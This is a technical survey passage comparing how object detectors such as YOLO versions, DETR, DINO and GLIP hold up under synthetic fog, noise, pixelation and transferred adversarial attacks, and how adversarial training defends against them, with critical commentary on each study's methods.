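In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) studied open-vocabulary detectors, which find whatever objects a user names in free text. For their graded test, they pixelated COCO images in five steps. At step s, they shrank the image by a factor of 2ˢ in each direction and enlarged it again. Shrinking reduces a pedestrian 64 pixels wide to 8 pixels at step 3 and 2 at step 5.

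Accuracy started to drop around step 3, and at steps 4 and 5 some detectors found almost nothing. The group also simulated motion blur and turbulence, the shimmer of hot air. The table gives AP at one strength of each disturbance.

| Detector | Clean | Pixelation | Turbulence | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLEE-Pro | 62.0 | 52.8 | 32.5 | 46.3 |
| MM-Grounding-DINO-L | 53.0 | 37.6 | 28.5 | 38.5 |
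| GLIP-L | 51.2 | 34.2 | 26.4 | 36.1 |
| GLIP-T | 46.6 | 26.2 | 18.1 | 29.6 |
| YOLO-World-L | 45.4 | 10.1 | 14.5 | 27.4 |

GLIP-T and YOLO-World-L differ by about a point on clean images and by 16 points under pixelation. Pathak and colleagues trace most such differences to the backbone, as Michaelis's group had for older detectors. Describing the disturbance in the text prompt hardly helped. They also report a direct test of object size, which the corruption benchmark lacked. Under pixelation, detectors kept more of their accuracy on objects larger than 96 by 96 pixels than on those smaller than 32 by 32. Detectors lost little accuracy on images with only one or two objects, and more on images with many.

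To find out where in the network the damage occurs, Pathak and colleagues compared the features, or lists of numbers, that each layer computes from an image. They projected the features onto a plane, where images the network treats alike appear close together. Disturbed images formed separate clusters in the early layers and overlapped more with clean images in the later ones. The researchers call this separation "feature collapse." Turbulence caused a clear separation, and motion blur caused little or none.

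They found similar patterns in BDD100K's real driving scenes. Features of cloudy and overcast images were distinct, much as under turbulence, while those of rainy and snowy images were not. They take this as support for using synthetic disturbances as a stand-in for real ones.

The accuracy figures weaken this argument. Before any training on driving scenes, GLIP-T's AP at an overlap of 0.50 was 47.4 on overcast images, 46.6 in fog, 43.7 in snow, 43.4 under partly cloudy skies and 41.7 in rain. The overcast images were the easiest even though their features were clearly separated. BDD100K also has no clear-weather photograph of each scene for comparison, so the clusters may partly reflect different streets or times of day. A synthetic disturbance that produces a similar plot doesn't necessarily cause a similar loss of accuracy.

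### The same detector in simulated and real fog

Pathak's group then trained GLIP-T on BDD100K in several ways and tested each version on other driving datasets. Foggy Cityscapes has simulated fog, used here at its thickest setting. DAWN has 926 real photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms. The two additions in the table leave the original network unchanged. One adds trainable values to the backbone's features, and the other passes information between the backbone's layers.

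| Version of GLIP-T | Simulated fog | Real fog | Real rain | Real snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4 | 32.6 | 40.5 | 38.5 |
| Whole detector retrained | 26.9 | 31.6 | 36.4 | 38.5 |
| Only image-text fusion retrained | 26.6 | 30.0 | 35.9 | 36.3 |
| Added values | 25.5 | 35.3 | 42.3 | 40.6 |
| Added exchange between layers | 25.8 | 33.3 | 41.6 | 38.3 |
| Both additions | 28.2 | 34.0 | 41.3 | 39.8 |

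Every trained version gained at least 4 points in simulated fog, but two of the five did worse than the original in real fog. Across all six versions, the correlation between results in simulated and real fog is about zero (−0.03). An engineer who relied on simulated fog would have chosen to retrain the whole detector rather than add values to the backbone, and would have lost almost 4 points in real fog.

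This result doesn't prove that the simulation is at fault. A detector trained on BDD100K learns about streets as well as weather, so a gain on Foggy Cityscapes may come from recognising street scenes better. Testing the detector on the same Cityscapes images without fog would separate the two effects. DAWN is also small, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

Combining the weather types can hide such losses. Retraining the whole detector raised AP on the full DAWN set from 33.8 to 36.0, but didn't raise it in any of the four weather types (fog, rain, snow and sand). This is possible because AP on a combined set is calculated by ranking all the boxes together, not by averaging the AP of each part.

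Simulated fog is more clearly useful as a supplement in training. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) found that training on simulated fog alone did not close the gap to real fog. Detectors trained first on simulated fog and then on real fog scored up to 1.2 points higher than those trained only on real fog. Mixing fog densities also helped, as three-quarters of the data with mixed densities worked about as well as the full amount with a single density.

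### Fog without distance

Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. The fraction of light that gets through, t = e^(−βd), falls with the distance d, and the fog adds its own brightness A:

x′ = t · x + (1 − t) · A

In fog with β = 0.02 per metre, t is 0.67 at 20 metres, so a car that differs from the road by 40 levels in clear air differs by 27. At 100 metres t is 0.14, and about 5 levels remain. A program that ignores distance and uses t = 0.4 everywhere leaves 16 levels at both distances. This makes the near car harder to see than it should be and the far car much easier to see, even though the far car is also smaller and detecting it depends more on contrast.

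Most photographs come without distance measurements, so the corruption benchmark's fog ignores distance. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) notes that an influential method for street scenes had to work with incomplete depth data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a study of drone detectors, uses a fixed rule that makes fog thicker near the centre of the image and thinner toward the edges, regardless of how far away the drone is.

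Labels are a further problem because a simulated foggy image normally keeps the boxes that people drew on the clear one. At 200 metres in the same fog, a difference of 40 levels shrinks to 0.7, which rounding may erase. If it does, the test counts a miss for a car that nobody could see. People who label real foggy photographs can mark only what they can see.

### Noise, combined disturbances and changed scenes

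Real noise enters an image before the camera's processing, while synthetic noise is usually added afterwards. The processing fills in missing colours from neighbouring pixels, smooths the image and compresses it, which makes the noise in neighbouring pixels similar. Suppose two images have noise of 10 levels, independent from pixel to pixel in one and in two-by-two-pixel blotches in the other. Halving the width and height by averaging each two-by-two block reduces the independent noise to 5 levels, but blotches that line up with the blocks stay at 10. A detector can therefore respond differently to two images with the same measured noise. In an extreme case, Ford and colleagues' classifier usually failed on noisy photographs after JPEG compression.

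Real weather also combines disturbances that the benchmark applies one at a time. Suppose fog reduces the contrast of an edge from 40 brightness levels to 10, and the camera's noise is also 10 levels. In fog without noise, the edge is faint but clean. In noise without fog, it is four times as strong as the noise. When both are present, the edge is no stronger than the noise. A detector could therefore score well on separate fog and noise tests but fail when the two occur together.

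Weather changes the objects in a scene as well as the view of them. Snow covers bicycles, while a synthetic snow filter only adds flakes in front of them. In rain, people carry umbrellas and the wet road reflects headlights. Mao and colleagues cite such changes as a reason to collect real images, since programs can't easily alter an object's shape or pose.

The mix of objects in a dataset can make bad weather look harmless. Suppose a detector finds 90% of near cars and 40% of distant ones on a clear day. Half the labelled cars are near, so it finds 65% overall. In fog it finds 85% of near cars and 35% of distant ones, but people can see and label fewer distant cars, so 80% of the labelled cars are near. The detector therefore finds 75% overall, although fog made it worse at both distances. Something similar may explain why GLIP-T scored higher on BDD100K's foggy images than on its partly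 cloudy ones.

### Uses of a synthetic test

These differences matter less when an engineer compares two versions of one detector. The drone study applies ten strengths of fog to the same images, so visibility changes but the scenes, objects and boxes do not. It compares a version trained on clear images with one trained on both clear and foggy images. It keeps each video and its foggy copies together in either the training or the test set, because a detector trained on the clear video would have an unfair advantage when tested on a foggy copy.

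Suppose the old version of a detector scores 50 on clear images and 40 in simulated fog, while the new version scores 53 and 39. The new version is better on clear images, but fog now lowers its score by 14 points instead of 10, so the engineer has found a regression and can look for its cause. With only real foggy photographs, the engineer would learn that the new version does slightly worse on them, but couldn't tell whether fog was responsible without clear photographs of the same scenes.

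A synthetic test can also show how much contrast or sharpness an image can lose before a detector starts to fail, and whether a repair helps with that disturbance. But to estimate how many pedestrians a detector will miss on a foggy road, an engineer needs labelled photographs from foggy roads, preferably taken with the camera the detector will use.

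## YOLO versions under both corruptions and attacks

If detectors ranked in the same order under corruptions and attacks, an engineer could pick a robust one with a single test. In *Delving into YOLO Object Detection Models*, Apostolidis and Papakostas (2025) tested 42 pretrained models, from YOLOv3 to YOLO11, under both corruptions and attacks, using 5,000 COCO images. Most versions come in several sizes, from n (nano), with about 3 million parameters, to x (extra large), with up to about 100 million.

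The study used six of the benchmark's fifteen corruptions, each at a single, unstated strength. It ran FGSM and PGD at ε = 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.1. Pixel values presumably ran from 0 to 1, so these limits equal about 2.6, 7.7, 12.8, 17.9 and 25.5 on the 0–255 scale. At the smallest limit, no model lost more than 0.4 points of AP, which is too little to rank them. The table shows the AP points lost by seven models, with both attacks at ε = 0.1.

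| Model | Clean AP | Fog | Pixelation | Gaussian noise | Impulse noise | Defocus blur | Motion blur | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 28.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 4.4 | 11.8 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| YOLOv4 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 8.9 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| YOLOX-l | 49.7 | 0.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 10.4 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| YOLOX-x | 51.1 | 0.9 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
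| YOLOv9-e | 55.6 | 1.1 | 7.8 | 5.8 | 11.7 | 6.2 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| YOLO11n | 39.5 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 10.4 | 15.0 | 6.1 | 7.8 | 12.1 | 8.2 |
| YOLO11x | 54.7 | 1.2 | 10.3 | 6.2 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 4.0 |

Fog did the least harm to almost every model, and impulse noise did the most harm to all of them. Even the two models least affected by impulse noise, YOLOX-x and YOLOv4, lost 8.9 points. Apostolidis and Papakostas conclude that YOLOX, released in 2021, is the most robust of the series, especially in its larger sizes.

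### Points lost and shares lost

A model that starts with a low score has fewer points to lose. YOLOv3 lost only 4.4 AP points to Gaussian noise, the fewest of all 42 models, but that was 15% of its clean AP. Under the noise, its AP was 24.3, half of YOLO11x's 48.5. Apostolidis and Papakostas acknowledge that low clean scores may make the losses of YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 look smaller.

The same problem affects the attack results. The attacks required images of 640 by 640 pixels, so each model's loss is measured against its AP on resized images.

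| Model | AP on resized images | AP after FGSM | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 27.8 | 21.4 | 6.4 | 23.0% |
| YOLOv4 | 28.9 | 22.7 | 6.2 | 21.5% |
| YOLOX-x | 35.4 | 31.1 | 4.3 | 12.1% |
| YOLOv9-e | 52.5 | 45.5 | 7.0 | 13.3% |
| YOLO11n | 36.8 | 24.7 | 12.1 | 32.9% |
| YOLO11x | 51.6 | 45.1 | 6.5 | 12.6% |

YOLOv3 had the sixth-smallest loss of the 42 models when measured in points, but the 31st-smallest when measured as a share. YOLOX-x stays first on both measures, but its lead over YOLO11x shrinks to half a percentage point.

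Resizing alone cut YOLOX-x's AP from 51.1 to its starting score of 35.4. The other three YOLOX models also lost 13 to 15 points, while no other model lost more than 4. The cause is unclear. Stretching the photographs into squares may have hurt YOLOX more than the others, or YOLOX may have received pixel values in a form it wasn't trained on. Resolution can't explain the drop, because *YOLOv7* (2022) lists the same clean scores for YOLOX at an input size of 640 pixels. Apostolidis and Papakostas suggest treating the resizing as an implicit attack. Counted that way, YOLOX-x lost 20.0 points to resizing and FGSM together, and YOLO11x lost 9.6.

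The YOLOv4 model tested seems to have had a problem even before the images were disturbed. Its AP on clean images was 28.2, whereas *YOLOv7* reports 49.7 for YOLOv4 on COCO's validation images. The model's small losses in accuracy are therefore weak evidence about the YOLOv4 design.

The corruption tests, which did not require resizing, better support the claim about YOLOX. YOLOX-x lost a smaller share than any other model under Gaussian noise (9.8%), impulse noise (17.4%) and motion blur (13.5%).

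### Large and small models

Larger models were more robust to attack. YOLO11n lost 12.1 points under FGSM and YOLO11x lost 6.5, and the other versions show the same trend. Larger models also did better in fog and Gaussian noise.

Apostolidis and Papakostas found that nano models often lost fewer AP points than larger ones under pixelation and blur. They suggest that large models learn finer detail and so depend on it more. The next table gives the losses as shares of clean AP for the smallest and largest models of each of five YOLO versions.

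| Version | Pixelation, smallest and largest | Defocus blur | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 9.9% and 14.8% | 15.7% and 11.7% | 21.3% and 15.0% |
| YOLOv6 | 8.8% and 15.2% | 15.2% and 15.0% | 16.8% and 14.6% |
| YOLOv8 | 13.7% and 17.2% | 14.8% and 11.3% | 19.9% and 13.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 12.5% and 18.2% | 16.6% and 16.0% | 17.9% and 15.6% |
| YOLO11 | 14.2% and 18.8% | 15.4% and 12.1% | 19.7% and 16.1% |

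The nano models' advantage under blur disappears, so it came from their low starting scores. Their advantage under pixelation remains. This could be because the models differ in how much they depend on fine detail, or because they detect different objects in clean images. If a nano model already misses most small, distant objects in a clean image, it can't lose those detections under pixelation.

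### Whether the rankings agree

A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The values below are calculated from the paper's published tables, and the paper does not report them itself. They compare the ranking of all 42 models under each corruption with their ranking under FGSM at ε = 0.1.

| Corruption | Ranking by points lost | Ranking by share lost |
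|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Fog | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Impulse noise | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Motion blur | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| Defocus blur | −0.12 | 0.43 |
| Pixelation | −0.11 | −0.15 |

The models rank almost identically under FGSM and Gaussian noise, but their ranking under pixelation is unrelated to either. YOLOv5n, for example, had the largest relative loss under FGSM (36%) but the third-smallest under pixelation (10%). The robustness score in the paper's heatmap averages all the losses, which hides such differences.

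Part of the agreement in the right-hand column arises because more accurate models lose a smaller share of their AP in many tests. The models' ranking by clean AP has a correlation of 0.81 with their ranking under FGSM. A partial correlation measures how well the rankings from two tests agree after controlling for clean AP. For FGSM and Gaussian noise it is about 0.87, so clean accuracy explains only a small part of their agreement.

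### Attacks no stronger than noise

This agreement matters little because the attacks barely worked. At ε = 0.03 (7.7 levels), PGD lowered the AP of YOLOv3u, an updated YOLOv3, by 0.8 points from 47.9. *Fluently Lying* (Kang and Baek, 2026) ran PGD at 8 levels on the smaller YOLOv3-tiny, using the detector's own gradient. The attack removed 95.9% of the model's AP at an overlap of 0.50 and 99.6% of its boxes.

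Apostolidis and Papakostas chose a black-box setting because real attackers rarely know a detector's parameters. FGSM and PGD still need a gradient from some model, and the researchers don't name the model they used. If it resembled some of the 42 detectors more than others, the similar ones would look more vulnerable than they are.

The attacks were so weak that random noise of the same size may have done more harm. The paper doesn't give the noise level, but the losses suggest severity 1. On average, the 42 models lost 16% of their AP to Gaussian noise and 17% to motion blur, which is closer to YOLO-World's losses at severity 1 (20% and 15%) than at severity 2 (36% and 32%).

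FGSM at ε = 0.07 changes images by 18 levels, almost as much as Gaussian noise at severity 1 (19 levels). It lowered the models' scores by 4.9 points on average, compared with 7.5 for the noise. FGSM lowered scores more than the noise only at 25.5 levels, where the drop was 8.6 points. A pattern computed on an unrelated model may act much like noise because it doesn't follow the tested model's own gradient, which gave attacks their advantage in the earlier comparisons at matched size.

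If so, the correlation of 0.96 mostly shows that the models rank similarly under two kinds of noise. It doesn't show whether the model that does best under noise would also do best against an attacker who has its parameters. To test that, researchers would have to attack each of the 42 models using its own gradient.

### A step as large as the limit

At ε = 0.1, PGD lowered every model's score less than FGSM did, by an average of 5.8 points compared with 8.6, although PGD is normally the stronger attack. One reason may be PGD's step size of 0.1, which equals the largest ε and is ten times the smallest.

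With a limit of 0.03, the first step moves a colour value by 0.1, and the projection pulls it back to 0.03 above or below the original. The result is exactly the image FGSM produces. Each later step again moves the value to one end of its range, so the attack can never produce a value in between. Kang and Baek used steps of a quarter of the limit, which allow finer adjustments.

With the large step and a limit of 0.1, a value that has moved up by 0.1 also returns to its original level if its gradient then changes sign. If the signs changed at random, a third of the values would end up unchanged, and the root mean square change would be 0.1 × √(2/3), or about 21 levels instead of 25.5.

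The smaller change can't be the whole explanation. At ε = 0.05, a step of 0.1 takes a value from one end of its range exactly to the other, so PGD and FGSM change the image equally. PGD still caused a smaller drop, 2.5 points compared with 3.1. Its repeated steps may also have fitted the pattern more closely to the model that supplied the gradient, making it less harmful to other models.

### Is SimOTA the reason?

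Apostolidis and Papakostas think the most likely source of YOLOX's robustness is SimOTA, the rule that determines which predictions are trained to detect which object. For each object, SimOTA ranks the predictions by how well their box and class match it, then assigns the few best ones to that object. The number varies, so a clearly visible bus might get ten predictions, while a half-hidden cup might get only two. They argue that the model therefore learns from its clearest examples and picks up fewer accidental details.

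They conclude by elimination that SimOTA explains YOLOX's results. YOLOX made five main changes to YOLOv3: separate branches for labels and boxes, strong data augmentation, no anchors, several positive predictions per object, and SimOTA. Each of the first four also appears in later versions that don't match YOLOX's results, so SimOTA is the only one they lack.

This reasoning works only if one feature is responsible, but Apostolidis and Papakostas themselves say that robustness is "not the result of any single feature" and probably comes from the combination of features. That combination could make YOLOX robust even if SimOTA added nothing on its own. Elsewhere in the paper, they credit the lack of anchors and the separate branches.

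SimOTA is also less distinctive than the argument requires. *YOLOv6* (2022) reports that an early version of that detector used SimOTA, but the developers switched to task alignment learning because SimOTA slowed training and gave worse, less stable results. YOLOv7 also uses the network's own predictions to decide which of them should learn each object, and it lost 19.7% of its AP to FGSM, more than the smaller YOLOX-m (15.6%).

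*YOLOX* (2021) tested SimOTA separately and found that it raised clean AP from 45.0 to 47.3. A similar test could settle the question about robustness by training YOLOX several times with SimOTA and several times with a simpler rule, then comparing the AP losses under noise and attacks. The four YOLOX models in the study can't replace this test because they differ in size but share the same design and training method.

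### Objects, classes and chance

Apostolidis and Papakostas also compared how the attacks affected detection of small, medium and large objects in the largest models of five YOLO versions. FGSM most degraded detection of small objects in YOLOX, YOLOv8 and YOLOv9, medium objects in YOLO11, and large objects in YOLOv10. PGD most degraded detection of medium objects in every version except YOLOv9, where it most degraded detection of small objects.

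The results for individual classes are even less consistent. Under PGD, "toaster" was the most robust class for YOLOv9 and YOLO11 but the most vulnerable for YOLOv8 and YOLOv10. YOLOv9 detected toasters better under attack than on clean images. Toasters are rare in COCO, so a few boxes can change their AP a lot, and these results are more likely due to chance than to the shape of toasters.

Chance could also affect the ranking of models. The study tested one trained copy of each model, and many differences are small. YOLOX-l lost 0.8 points in fog, YOLOX-x 0.9 and YOLOv9-e 1.1. Apostolidis and Papakostas note that they couldn't measure variation between training runs without retraining. They could still have estimated the uncertainty from the choice of images by repeatedly resampling the 5,000 images and recalculating the points lost. Kang and Baek saw clean AP vary by up to 3 points between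 runs of an unchanged model, which they attribute to the graphics processor.

The tests also leave out darkening, so they don't show which version would cope best at night.

### Newer versions

*Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) covers two newer versions, YOLO26 and YOLO27. *YOLO26* (2025) describes a detector that works without non-maximum suppression and assigns training labels by a rule designed for small objects. Both changes affect parts of the detector that earlier studies linked to robustness or to particular attacks, so the 2025 rankings may not apply to YOLO26.

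Tests of recent YOLO versions often cover distortions but not adversarial attacks. *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of YOLO Models* (2025) compared five models on underwater images, and YOLOv12m was the best overall. Its score fell from 77.0 on the original images to 71.2 at low contrast, 55.7 under blur and 19.2 under noise.

*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) comes closer to testing both corruptions and attacks, but it applies them together. It places adversarial patches in COCO photographs and then adds natural noise. The patches came from attacks on image classifiers, not detectors.

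| Detector | Clean AP | AP with patch and noise | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 36.9 | 20.9 | 43% |
| YOLOv8 | 36.7 | 15.9 | 57% |
| YOLOv11 | 45.7 | 25.5 | 44% |

The patch alone lowered Faster R-CNN's AP only to 33.6, so most of the drop came when noise was added. The comparison has no results for noise alone, so it is unclear whether the patch made the noise more harmful or the noise would have done nearly as much damage by itself. The comparison also doesn't show that YOLOv11 is more robust than YOLOv8, because the models may have differed in size. Their clean scores are close to those of a nano YOLOv8 and a small YOLO11, and in Apostolidis and Papakostas's results, the small models of both versions lost less to noise and attacks than the nano ones.

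## Attacks carried from one detector to another, and training against them

FGSM and PGD did little damage to the 42 YOLO models, probably because the attack patterns came from a different model. Attacks usually weaken when transferred from one detector to another, and the size of that loss is clearest when the results are compared with those of attacks that have full access to the target detector.

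### Attacks with full access

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *NumbOD*, attacked detectors whose parameters they could access. On COCO, Faster R-CNN's AP at an overlap of 0.50 was 51.0 on clean images. Attacks that changed each colour value by at most 8 levels lowered it to 17.8 with FGSM, 4.0 with PGD and 0.4 with the group's own attack, NumbOD.

For each object, NumbOD selects the predicted boxes that overlap it best. It then changes the image so that these boxes move toward the top-left corner, the score for the true label falls, and the score for background rises. Another part of its loss favors changes to fine texture over changes to broad areas of light and dark, which makes the attack harder to see.

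NumbOD uses only a detector's final outputs and their gradients, so it also works on detectors without a region proposal network. It lowered the AP of nine detectors on COCO to between 0.3 and 5.5. Deformable DETR, a later version of DETR, fell from 60.8 to 1.7, so its transformer design did not protect it from an attacker who had its parameters.

White-box results also depend on the implementation. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the TOG attack lowered Faster R-CNN's AP to 8.9 with a limit of 8 levels. Nguyen and colleagues reimplemented TOG in a different software library and ran it for 10 steps with a limit of 10 levels, which lowered Faster R-CNN's AP only from 58.1 to 25.8.

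### Two copies of YOLOv3

An attack can transfer poorly even between two versions of the same detector. Winter and colleagues computed TOG's untargeted attack on the YOLOv3 that TOG's developers had used, and AP on Pascal VOC fell from 78.7 to 1.9, a loss of 98%. When they tested the attack on a YOLOv3 from MMDetection, a widely used collection of detectors, AP fell from 75.8 to 59.5, a loss of 22%. The vanishing attack reduced AP to 17.2 on the first version and 66.9 on the second.

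TOG's developers had concentrated on white-box attacks. For their main comparison, Winter's group chose four newer attacks, most of them designed to transfer:

- OSFD distorts the features inside the network. It weakens those that matter most for an object and strengthens those around it, and it accepts any kind of error.
- EBAD aims for wrong labels. It computes the change on several detectors at once and uses the loss of one "victim" detector to refine it.
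- CAA also aims for wrong labels, and takes into account which objects usually appear together.
- PhantomSponges adds one pattern to every image to create false boxes.

The comparison has no vanishing attack because no recent one had published code.

### Four attacks on seven detectors

Winter and colleagues tested these attacks on seven detectors trained on COCO, using VOC photographs. The table gives the percentage of AP each detector lost, at an overlap of 0.50. CAA and EBAD, both run at ε = 30, used YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, and YOLOv3 was EBAD's victim detector here.

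| Detector | Backbone | Clean AP | CAA | EBAD | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 75.8 | 92.1 | 74.5 | 91.3 | 70.4 | 67.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 89.8 |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 78.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 |
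| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4 |
| YOLOX-l | CSPNet | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| DINO | Swin-L | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

DINO, a more recent relative of DETR, was far less affected by the transferred attacks than the other detectors. Its AP was still about 65 under OSFD computed on YOLOv3, and CAA and EBAD lowered its AP by less than 5%. PhantomSponges, which is not in the table, lowered DINO's AP by 2.3% and that of the other detectors by 11% to 19%.

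The results of Winter and colleagues don't fit well with their description of this as a gap between convolutional networks and transformers. DETR is a transformer with a convolutional backbone, and it lost about 90% of its AP to OSFD. Mask R-CNN has a transformer backbone, Swin-T, and lost 78% to 86% to the versions computed on convolutional detectors. YOLOX has no transformer, yet CAA harmed it much less than it harmed DETR.

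The backbone may matter more. OSFD computed on Faster R-CNN did the most harm to the three detectors that share its ResNet-50 backbone, including DETR. DINO lost the most when the attack was computed on Mask R-CNN, whose backbone is a smaller version of DINO's. DINO has the largest backbone and the highest clean AP of the seven detectors, and either could contribute to its resistance. Testing DINO with a ResNet-50 backbone would help separate these explanations.

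The benchmark also never attacks DINO with DINO's own gradient, so its results apply only to an attacker who has access to other detectors but not to DINO. Deformable DETR's collapse under NumbOD suggests that the results would be very different if the attacker had full access.

### Separate scores for boxes and labels

To see how the detectors fail, Winter's group used two scores besides AP. AP<sub>loc</sub> treats all classes as one, so a dog labelled as a cat still counts as found. The classification success ratio is the share of true objects for which the well-placed box with the highest confidence has the right label. If a detector misses three of ten objects and mislabels two, its ratio is 50%.

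EBAD lowered YOLOv3's classification ratio by 51.0% and its AP<sub>loc</sub> by 19.5%, as expected of an attack on labels. OSFD computed on YOLOv3 lowered the ratio by 70.2% and AP<sub>loc</sub> by 93.5%. Under this attack, YOLOv3 still found and correctly labelled about a quarter of the objects, but its AP<sub>loc</sub> fell to 5.2, probably because false boxes outranked the correct ones.

The classification ratio doesn't fully isolate labelling errors, since a missed object lowers it as much as a mislabelled one. It also leaves out false boxes.

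### How visible the attacks are

Some of the transferred attacks were noticeable. Winter and colleagues measured visibility with LPIPS, which compares the features a trained network computes from the original and the changed image. A higher value means a more visible change. The group judged informally that people hardly notice changes below 0.2 and can see artefacts above 0.3.

The next table gives approximate root mean squares, calculated from the group's average Euclidean lengths on the assumption that a typical VOC photograph is 500 by 375 pixels.

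| Attack | Largest change (levels) | Root mean square (levels) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 10 | 6 | 0.11 |
| CAA, ε = 10 | 44 | 6 | 0.13 |
| OSFD from YOLOv3 | 7 | 11 | 0.20 |
| PhantomSponges | 90 | 13 | 0.23 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 56 | 13 | 0.31 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 30 | 16 | 0.40 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 50 | 27 | 0.62 |

LPIPS rises with the root mean square of the perturbation and is only weakly related to its largest change. Winter's group concludes that it would be better to limit an attack by the perturbation's Euclidean length than by the largest change per pixel. Their most striking example is OSFD, which has the smallest maximum change but is more visible than EBAD at ε = 10.

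OSFD is a doubtful example, though. The table gives a root mean square change of 11 and a maximum of 7, but a root mean square can't exceed the maximum. The group measured the maximum at the size OSFD works with and the other values after resizing the image to its original size. Resizing must therefore account for part of the measured change, and perhaps for part of the LPIPS score.

Even so, a transferred attack can do far more harm than noise. An OSFD attack generated on YOLOv3 reduced YOLOX-l's AP by 84% with a pixel change of about 11 levels. In Apostolidis and Papakostas's tests on COCO, Gaussian noise that was probably stronger reduced the same model's AP by 12%.

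### Resizing or brightening an attacked image

Some attacks stop working when the image is resized. Winter and colleagues tried AFOG, a recent attack computed directly on transformer-based detectors, with a limit of 30 levels. It lowered DETR's AP to 13.2 on images at the size used for the attack, but DETR scored 66.6 after they returned the images to their original size. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, so a pattern that raises one pixel by 8 levels and lowers the next by 8 can cancel out.

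Zhou and colleagues tested whether two of the benchmark's corruptions would make NumbOD ineffective. They applied brightness changes and, separately, spatter, which imitates drops on the lens, to the attacked images. At severity 5, Faster R-CNN's average AP stayed below 25, and they conclude that the attack resists both corruptions.

AP could have recovered substantially within that limit. NumbOD alone had reduced it to 0.4, so a score near 25 would mean that the corruptions had undone much of the attack. The corruptions also lower AP on clean images, which hides part of any recovery. A more informative test would compare clean and attacked images at each severity level and include darkening.

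### Changes far from the object

An attack can affect the detection of an object without changing the object's pixels. Doan, Yüksel and Cheng (2022), in *Butterfly Effect Attack*, changed only the right half of street photographs from the KITTI dataset and looked for errors in the left half. They used a genetic algorithm, without gradients, that started with 101 patterns. In each of 100 rounds, it swapped and altered the patterns' pixels and kept the best patterns, favouring those that were faint, far from any object and harmful to the detections.

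In the untouched half, boxes changed size, detections disappeared and the detector reported a person where there was none. Some patterns even made the detector find an object it had previously missed.

Doan and his co-authors trained 25 copies of YOLOv5 and 25 of DETR and tested each on 16 images. Smaller changes did more harm to DETR, probably because it is a transformer, whose attention mechanism lets any part of an image influence any other. YOLOv5 was less sensitive, but in one photograph a change on the left made it miss bicycles on the right.

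These results are consistent with DINO's resistance in the benchmark, because Doan's group tested each pattern on the detector it was computed on, while the benchmark tested DINO on patterns computed on other detectors. The group measured the overlap between the boxes before and after the change, so the results don't show how much AP either detector lost.

### Training on attacked images

The most common defence is adversarial training, which uses attacked images as training data. In the form that Mądry and colleagues proposed for classifiers, it solves

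min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and δ for a change within the permitted limit. At each step, the training program attacks the current model, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked images. The next attack is computed against the adjusted model. For a detector, the designer must also decide whether the attacks target labels, boxes or both.

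Winter's group fine-tuned YOLOv3 on VOC images altered by the attacks from their benchmark. The table shows the resulting AP on clean images and under four attacks. For the last row, three-quarters of the training images were altered with OSFD and one-quarter with EBAD.

| Training images | Clean | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 50 | OSFD | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
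| PhantomSponges | 74.1 | 35.4 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| OSFD and EBAD | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

The mixture of an attack that causes errors of every kind and one that targets labels gave the best overall protection, but it lowered clean AP by 2.8 points. Its average AP over all eight attacks in the full test was 69.7, compared with 67.0 for OSFD alone. Worst-case AP rose more, from 53.5 to 64.8, which matters more if the attacker can choose the attack. Mixing OSFD with CAA helped less.

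Training on the same mixture lowered clean AP more for Faster R-CNN, from 80.4 to 74.3. Protection against one attack also carried over less well to others. After training on EBAD alone, Faster R-CNN scored only 33.7 under the OSFD attack computed on Faster R-CNN.

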